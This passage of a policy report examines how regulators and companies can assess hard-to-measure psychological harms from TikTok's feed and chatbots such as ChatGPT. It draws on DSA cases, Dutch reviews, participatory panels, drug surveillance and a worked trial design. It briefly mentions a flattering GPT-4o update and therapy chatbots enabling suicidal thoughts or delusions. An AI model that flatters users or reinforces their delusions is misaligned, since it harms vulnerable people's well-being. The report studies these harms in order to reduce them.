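TikTok's 2025 assessment addressed rabbit holes under the term "Concentrated Content", according to *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026). TikTok accepted that repeated viewing could harm well-being even when every video complied with its rules, and that its recommender system could contribute to extended use. For adults, however, it attributed the risks to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", which puts more of the responsibility on the user.

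TikTok then gave one set of ratings to a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also included social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the severity as medium-high and the probability as likely. After accounting for its safeguards, it rated the remaining risk as medium.

The evidence for that last rating included the number of videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But TikTok's main safeguard against rabbit holes is a system that spaces out similar videos that don't break the rules. If that system fails and a girl watches forty permitted videos about loneliness in one evening, the number of removals doesn't change.

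Isola argues that the right measure is how often and for how long users get a harmful series of recommendations. TikTok did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. It reported how many people had adopted its user tools, but not what the tools had achieved.

TikTok had both a practical and a commercial reason to use removals as a proxy. Removals are easy to count. TikTok could also count how many similar videos it showed each user in an evening, but it would have to decide which videos are similar and how many are too many. Those decisions are harder than counting, and either one could give the Commission evidence against the company.

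### Does the duty cover ChatGPT's conversations?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that had previously contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI must comply with the extra duties within four months of notification, "i.e. by January 2027". These duties include assessing and reducing risks to users' physical and mental well-being. If publication takes as long as it did for the first platforms, outsiders will not be able to read OpenAI's assessment until 2028.

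ChatGPT's search function was already far above the threshold, with an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025 (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026, *Between search and platform*). The Commission took nearly another year to designate it, partly because ChatGPT did not fit neatly into a law that legislators finished in 2022.

It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. Suppose a recently divorced man asks for the opening hours of a local support group, and ChatGPT searches the web to answer. He then talks to it about his divorce for two hours without another search. On a narrow reading, OpenAI must assess the first exchange but not the two-hour conversation. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries, so a narrow reading could exclude more than half of them.

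OpenAI's statement to PYMNTS, quoted in *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, refers only to search: "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA." The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, which draws on reporting by Politico, also describes the designation as leaving conversations largely uncovered. Christel Schaldemose, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the DSA, said that risks from the chatbot itself, such as emotional dependency and manipulative design, fall outside the law's strongest obligations.

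The argument for a wider duty begins with Article 34, which also covers a service's "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function may be a related system. They add that the Commission does not appear to have separated ChatGPT's functions in its decision. They argue that even if chat doesn't count, OpenAI would have to examine how its model's design affects the search answers.

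Lorente and Gardhouse, who work at the AI policy group The Future Society, argue that ChatGPT serves the same purpose as a search engine even when it answers from its training data. Their argument is persuasive when a user asks for a fact, but much less so when a user wants sympathy, because someone talking about his divorce, for example, isn't looking for information.

The Commission could have called ChatGPT an online platform instead. Platforms have some legal protection for what their users post, though, and OpenAI might have claimed similar protection for text its own model writes. Lorente and Gardhouse would have combined the two categories, partly because users can build and share customised versions of ChatGPT.

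The wider reading seems more practical. Search and conversation alternate in the same window, so it would be difficult to study their effects on a user's mental health separately. But the full text of the decision was not public when The Next Web reported on it in September, so nobody outside the Commission could be sure how far the duty went. On either reading, these rules would not cover a separate companion app with five million devoted users, because it is below the size threshold.

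### Enforcement before measurement

A company can be fined for a poor assessment alone. In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products on its site. The fine came two years after Temu's designation, and the DSA sets no deadline for finishing a case, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). In July the Commission issued preliminary findings against Instagram and Facebook over addictive design.

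Temu's failure was easier to prove than TikTok's is likely to be. An inspector can buy a toy and test whether it is legal, but there is no similar test for whether a video feed has deepened somebody's depression. To investigate TikTok's addictive design, the Commission had to study the company's internal data, review the scientific research and interview experts on behavioural addiction. It did much of the analysis that it said TikTok's own assessment lacked.

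Naming mental well-being in the law gave the Commission the authority to investigate TikTok's assessment of it. After Three Mile Island, American regulators could lawfully decline to study residents' distress at all, whereas TikTok has to defend the quality of its assessment. But the law did not specify which indicators TikTok should use or provide outsiders with the figures needed to check the result. Few regulators could repeat such an investigation every year for all 28 services the Commission has now designated.

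Dittmer would prefer binding rules on design. Isola notes that a proposed EU law, the Digital Fairness Act, may require companies to let users turn off autoplay and endless scrolling. Such a rule is easier to enforce, since an inspector only has to look for the switch. However, it covers only features that lawmakers already suspect are harmful, and an assessment is supposed to find the others.

The law firm Slaughter and May points out that OpenAI will have little guidance for its first assessment. Its product also changes faster than most. OpenAI could start with its existing tests for emotional reliance, but Article 34 covers the person's well-being, so it would also need to find out how its users are doing.

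## How can hard-to-measure harms be kept in an assessment?

OpenAI has to start assessing its users' well-being by January 2027, and no regulator has told it which measures to use. Methods that other fields have used to deal with similar gaps could help, but no single remedy addresses every way an assessment can miss a serious harm. Assessors may leave the harm out of scope or include it without measuring it, or decision-makers may ignore the result.

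### Outside advice on scope

The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment, a permanent expert body, advises on what an environmental assessment should cover and later checks the finished report. For each case, it forms a working group of specialists who have no stake in the project. This mainly helps with harms that might otherwise be left out of scope, because outsiders have less reason to exclude an awkward subject.

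The Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment advised on 50 draft scopes in 2023 and recommended further research in every case, according to its *Annual report 2023*. It also reviewed 64 finished assessments and found that 58 lacked information essential to the decision. A reviewer whose job is to find gaps may find too many, and recommending more research in all 50 cases is a reason to suspect this. The gaps may also not concern the harms that are hardest to measure. In 2017 the missing information was mostly about protected nature areas and greener alternatives, according to the Commission's *Advisory reports in the Netherlands*.

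The Commission has less influence over what authorities do next. They added information to only 16 of the 64 assessments, and only six of those 16 then contained enough. Dutch judges often rely on the Commission's opinion when somebody challenges a project, which gives authorities some reason to take that opinion into account.

The Commission spent €3.45 million on 139 Dutch advisory reports in 2023, or about €25,000 each. In mid-2014 the government began charging authorities for the advice and made fewer reviews compulsory. The Commission issued about 25% fewer reports in 2015 than in 2014, according to its *Annual report 2015*. The Commission's *Fewer advisory reports* cites research that high fees put off many municipalities. A similar body for AI would probably need central funding and some compulsory reviews.

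### A record of every omission

An easier remedy is to make assessors list each harm they considered and left out, with the reason, who made the decision, and when it will be reviewed. One entry might read "Loneliness: in scope but not measured, because the trial lasts two weeks", and another "Loss of skill: outside the legal definition". Readers could then tell whether a harm was left out because it was out of scope or because it was hard to measure. The list would also make unknowns visible, unlike Canada's form, which gives them the lowest score.

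Assessments can cover only the harms "that we know how to look for", as *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* (Moss, Singh and colleagues, 2021) puts it. Mehta and colleagues therefore propose a document that developers keep updating. They build on a format called Reward Reports, in which designers write down what they expect a system to do, log every change, and check its performance after release. They would also incorporate users' complaints, much as agencies handle public comments. Neither work reports a trial showing that such records change what companies do.

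Writing the list takes a few hours, but the legal risk may be a greater burden. A plaintiff could use an entry about loneliness to argue that the company knew of the danger. In the United States, a law requiring such entries might also face the free-speech objection that blocked California's assessments of harm to children. A government that buys software could avoid much of the free-speech problem by asking for the list in its contracts.

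### Asking the people affected

Ordinary people readily think of psychological harms. In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked 295 Americans to choose a use of AI and describe how it could do harm. When the participants considered misuse and unintended consequences, 35% named social or psychological effects, and slightly fewer named economic ones. About 13% mentioned manipulation and 12% mental harm. The survey was cheap, as participants were paid roughly $1,200 in total.

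But only 2% mentioned social isolation, so a company that relied on a survey like this might still leave loneliness off its list. The participants were also guessing about imagined products, and the harms they mentioned most often were not necessarily the most serious. Mun and colleagues present the results as a complement to experts' lists.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, designed a more formal process for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a proposed NHS collection of scans that AI developers could apply to use. Under the institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), each development team would spend three to five hours describing the best and worst outcomes of its project. The team would consider how important and urgent each harm was, how hard it would be to put right, and how easily anyone could detect it. The question about detection is useful because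 it makes developers discuss harms that nobody would notice, which they might otherwise skip.

Next, eight to twelve people from a paid panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public would question the developers, with two independent experts to help. An NHS note-taker would write an account for the panellists to check. A committee would read the account and decide whether the developers could have the scans. The panel adds harms to what the assessment covers, and the findings are harder to ignore because the committee can refuse access.

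The institute stresses that this is "not an implementation case study". The platform did not yet exist, so the work can inform the design of such a process but can't show whether it prevents harm. The institute had first wanted developers to run their own workshops, but found through interviews that this would be too onerous, particularly for small research labs. It also worried that developers might play down the panel's concerns. It therefore gave the job to the NHS AI Lab, which is sensible as long as the lab has enough funding. The government later cut the lab's budget from £250 million to £139 million, according to Digital Health's *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m*.

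### Standards for evidence without statistics

After a panel describes a harm, the assessor has to decide how much weight to give the description. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) warns that a focus on numbers can leave out the stories and experiences of people affected by a technology. Agreed standards for interviews and case histories would help with harms that are in scope but have no measure. The standards could, for example, require assessors to explain how they chose their interviewees, look for cases that contradict the pattern they find, and say in advance what kind of account would change the decision.

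Drug regulators already act on case reports, in which a doctor describes what happened to a particular patient. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* cites an analysis of 19 medicines that regulators withdrew between 2002 and 2011. The regulators commonly relied on case reports, though less so over time.

A case report is most convincing when the harm is unusual and follows quickly, as when a healthy person's liver fails a week after they start a new pill. Depression in someone who has used a chatbot for a year is much weaker evidence that the product caused harm, because depression is common and has many causes. Standards for case reports would have to give less weight to cases like the second. Meeting those standards would also cost money, since careful interviews need trained staff.

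### Staged release with well-being outcomes

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small group and expands only if the results are acceptable. OpenAI did this with the flattering GPT-4o update, but it measured whether users liked the new version. If a company also surveys users' loneliness or mood, it can measure harms it could otherwise only guess at. If it also commits in advance to stopping the expansion at a particular result, its managers will find bad news harder to ignore.

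The British trial of warm and cold chatbots showed that researchers can randomly assign a chatbot's personality and follow users for a month. Simulated users can catch some problems before any human tries a new version. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which simulated teenagers and adults have six-turn conversations with a model, and evaluators look for behaviour that experts link to psychological, social or physical effects. These tests are cheap to repeat, but they measure what the chatbot writes, and six turns are too few to show what happens to a person over months.

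Experience with cancer drugs suggests that early release needs serious follow-up. Between 2011 and 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave 52 new cancer drugs accelerated approval, which allows earlier release on less complete evidence. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, 36 of them later had a safety action, usually a new warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. The first safety action typically came about two years after approval. Cancer patients may reasonably accept that risk for a chance to live longer, but few people need a friendlier chatbot as urgently as these patients need treatment.

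### Drug-safety surveillance and the Chantix warning

Regulators expect to miss some harms before a drug's release, so surveillance continues afterwards. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third of the new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action. One case shows that surveillance can deal with psychiatric harm.

The FDA approved varenicline, an anti-smoking drug sold as Chantix, in May 2006. The trials before approval had left out people with mental illness, although American adults with depression were about twice as likely to smoke as others, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Panel Recommends Removing Boxed Warning from Chantix Label*. Reports of suicidal behaviour, hostility and depression followed. In 2009 the FDA put its strongest warning on the drug and required the manufacturer, Pfizer, to study the risk.

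The resulting trial, EAGLES, ran at 140 centres in 16 countries. *Efficacy and safety of pharmacotherapies for smoking cessation in anxiety disorders* notes that American and European regulators had requested it. Smokers with and without psychiatric diagnoses took varenicline, another drug, a nicotine patch or a placebo for 12 weeks, and researchers followed them for 12 more. The researchers combined 16 kinds of psychiatric event into one outcome, as *Medication-assisted quit rates in participants with smoking-related diseases in EAGLES* explains. This gave them more events to compare than any single symptom would have.

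*Tobacco use disorder in patients with other mental disorders* reports that the trial of 8,144 participants found no significant increase in psychiatric events from either drug, whether or not people had a psychiatric diagnosis. The FDA removed the warning in December 2016, after nearly a decade of scrutiny (Perrone, 2016, *US drops bold warning from anti-smoking pills Chantix, Zyban*).

Beard, Jackson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* that a trial may find no difference because there is none or because its data are not sensitive enough. With about 2,000 people in each treatment group, the EAGLES trial could have detected a rise in the rate of an event from 4% to 6%, but probably not a doubling of an event that affects one person in a thousand.

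The false alarm may also have done harm. Davies and Thomas (2016), in *The Food and Drug Administration and varenicline*, argued that patients and doctors would take the warning to mean that the drug caused psychiatric problems, which the evidence did not support. In the trial, varenicline helped more people quit than the other treatments did, so the warning may have kept some people smoking.

The case is good evidence that a regulator can follow up scattered reports of psychological harm with a proper measurement if it can make the manufacturer pay for a trial. A trial of an AI product would have to finish much sooner, because results that arrived ten years after a chatbot's release would describe a product no longer in use.

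### Reports of psychological injury

Surveillance depends on somebody reporting what went wrong. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has made clear that these reports should cover psychological injury. The MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) gives manufacturers examples of serious incidents, such as a therapy chatbot enabling suicidal thoughts or delusions. Such examples bring a harm into scope because staff then know what to look for. A study cited by the MHRA shows why they are needed, since only 26% of trials of digital mental health tools reported adverse events in their main publication.

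The British duty covers medical devices, so it generally doesn't apply to an ordinary chatbot that people use for comfort. In the United States, according to Mondaq's *The AI Chatbot Is In*, FDA advisers have discussed what evidence generative AI devices for mental health should need before release and how companies should monitor them afterwards.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor that covers AI more broadly. It groups news articles by type of harm, using AI-written labels. One entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), is labelled "Psychological". Another, *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits* (2026), covers wrongful-death suits. The monitor can alert an assessor to a kind of harm, but it can't provide a rate, because it counts news coverage and has no data on how many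 people used each chatbot without trouble. Direct reports from users and doctors would be better, though they also tend to increase when a story is in the news. These reports are fairly cheap to collect but expensive to have clinicians investigate.

### Data for outside researchers

Moss and colleagues think the worst outcome would be for technology companies to choose the metrics, which they consider more dangerous than letting companies do the measuring. Researchers with access to a company's data can test for a harm that the company chose not to measure and publish the results, which makes them harder to ignore. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines.

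The Gender Shades audits are the best evidence that independent measurements can influence companies, although those researchers needed only the products. Chat logs are much more sensitive than photographs of faces, since they can contain confessions, diagnoses and other people's secrets. A company could reduce the risk to users by running researchers' calculations on its own computers and releasing only totals, but this takes staff time and leaves the researchers partly dependent on the company they are studying.

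### The case for a narrow scope

If an agency can study only six effects properly, it should pick the six that seem most serious, even if they are hard to measure, and put the others on the list of omissions. Someone can accept that psychological harm is serious and still want to keep it out of impact assessments, because officials have limited time and a chapter on loneliness competes for it with a chapter on discrimination. In the past, wider scope has produced longer documents without better decisions. The Dutch record adds to this worry, since expert reviewers who always ask for more research won't shorten assessments. These concerns support limiting the number of harms that assessors study in depth, but they don't support choosing those harms by how easy they are to measure.

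Critics also fear speculation, and Chantix is a strong example for them. Thousands of alarming reports about the drug led to a warning that a large trial did not support, and the warning may have harmed people who wanted to stop smoking. But the reports justified running the trial. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument against treating a suspicion as a finding than against investigating it.

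There is a real risk that assessors who have to report on feelings will invent numbers for them, as OpenAI's overly exact pass rates for emotional reliance show. But assessors don't have to produce a score. The Ada Lovelace Institute chose not to ask for one because it wanted developers to understand a wider range of effects. Canada's scoring system, by contrast, gives exact totals for harms that officials barely examined. False precision is a reason to report ranges and explain doubts in any assessment, including a narrow one.

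The objection that these requirements burden small organisations is harder to answer. Fees discouraged Dutch municipalities, small British labs could not have run their own panels, and few companies could pay for a trial like Pfizer's. Requiring one for every chatbot would give the largest developers an advantage over new competitors. Regulators can share the cost through central panels, or limit the heaviest duties to products with many users. But a size threshold would exempt a small companion app, which may attract the lonely users who are most at risk. The objection is therefore partly right, because no arrangement fully protects both small companies and their users.

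The strongest alternative to wider assessment is to rely on the courts. A judge or jury can decide what happened to one person without predicting how many others will suffer, and can award damages for grief without a unit to measure it. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to find safer designs, including ones that no regulator would have thought of. Consumer law can punish a company for falsely marketing a chatbot as a therapist. Legislators can restrict particular practices directly. According to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), US states introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law.

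Some courts are open to such claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the suit over the death of the teenager who had used Character.AI go forward. *Mental Health AI*, from the legal information site AI Standard of Care, interprets the ruling as establishing that AI software can be a "product" for strict liability, which makes a company responsible for a defect even if it was not careless. But this was an early decision by one trial court, and it did not settle what caused the death. The legal scholar Mindy Nunez Duffourc says in Healthcare in Europe's *AI chatbots for mental health* that AI characters often don't count as products under existing safety rules and so escape checks before release.

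The argument for relying on courts holds for grave injuries to identifiable people, but it is weak for small harms spread across a population, because nobody will sue over becoming slightly lonelier, even if ten million others did too. Injured users need evidence of what a company knew or could have found out, and an assessment may provide it. But the threat of a lawsuit discourages companies from writing candid assessments. Lawmakers could stop plaintiffs from using assessments in court, but that would take useful evidence away from people who had been badly hurt.

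### An illustrative case: memory and a warmer persona

Suppose a company wants to give its chatbot, which has 20 million users, long-term memory and a warmer persona. (The example and its figures are invented.) The chatbot would remember a user's job, worries and family quarrels from month to month, and greet the user like an old friend.

Under a checklist design, a manager confirms that the company encrypts the memories and that users can delete them. Engineers test whether the new version gives dangerous instructions or treats groups differently. On the line for mental health, the manager writes "low risk: our policies prohibit harmful content". In a two-week trial, approval rises by 4% and people come back more often. The company releases both features to everyone, and nobody plans another review.

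Under the fuller design, outside reviewers add three subjects to the scope: attachment, time spent with other people, and delusions that the chatbot might remember and build on. They leave out political persuasion because everyday chat seems to have little effect on it, record that reason, and set a date to reconsider. The company then sets up a paid panel that includes heavy users and people who have recently lost a partner. One panellist says a user could grieve if an update wiped the chatbot's memory, so the reviewers expand the scope to include distress after losing the feature.

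Simulated users first test the new version, both in single conversations and over thirty linked ones, because memory has no effect in a first conversation. The company then recruits 48,000 volunteers and randomly gives each of them the old version, memory only, the warmer persona only, or both. Testing the features together as well as separately helps avoid OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o, when changes that had looked good individually combined badly. The company reserves a third of the places for people who already use the chatbot for companionship, because the first Chantix trials left out the patients doctors most needed to know about.

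The main outcome is the share of people whose score on a standard loneliness questionnaire gets clearly worse, because an average could hide a badly affected minority. The company also records how often participants see friends in person, and whether they want the chatbot more while liking it less. It doesn't count approval or return visits as evidence of safety. With 12,000 people in each group, 8,400 should finish even if 30% drop out, which is enough to detect a rise from 5% to 6% in the share whose loneliness clearly worsens.

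The trial starts on 1 March 2027. An independent committee checks the results on 15 March and 12 April and can stop any version early if the difference reaches two percentage points. The main review is on 24 May. Everyone then returns to the old version, and a final survey on 16 August shows whether any harm has lasted and how people coped with losing the new features.

The committee publishes its rules before the trial. It will halt a version if the whole 95% range for the difference is above zero, meaning that the data point clearly to harm. It will let a version expand only if the whole range is below one percentage point. Anything else stays on hold until there is more evidence. The results on 24 May might look like this:

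| Version | Loneliness clearly worse | Difference from old version, in percentage points (95% range) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5.0% | | |
| Memory only | 5.1% | 0.1 (−0.6 to 0.8) | Expand after the August survey |
| Warmer persona only | 5.4% | 0.4 (−0.3 to 1.1) | Hold |
| Both | 6.2% | 1.2 (0.5 to 1.9) | Halt |

The committee holds back the warmer persona because the data can't rule out a rise of more than one point, the problem Beard and colleagues describe. Many companies would describe the same result as "no significant effect" and release the persona. The committee halts the combined version because, if the same difference held among all 20 million users, about 240,000 more people would become clearly lonelier.

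The trial is still far too small to detect a slight increase in psychosis or suicide. The company therefore introduces memory in random order over six months, so that outside researchers can compare users who have it with those still waiting for it. Users, relatives and doctors can report psychological injuries. If clinicians confirm five cases in which the chatbot recalled a user's delusion and added to it, the company stops giving memory to new users until the committee has studied the conversations. Further reviews follow six and twelve months after the release, and whenever the company replaces the underlying model.

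Paying each volunteer $20 costs $960,000, or about five cents per chatbot user, and the trial delays the release by nearly six months. A start-up with 40,000 users could not fill the four groups even if all of them volunteered. It would have to join a shared trial with other small companies, or accept a weaker test and expand more slowly.
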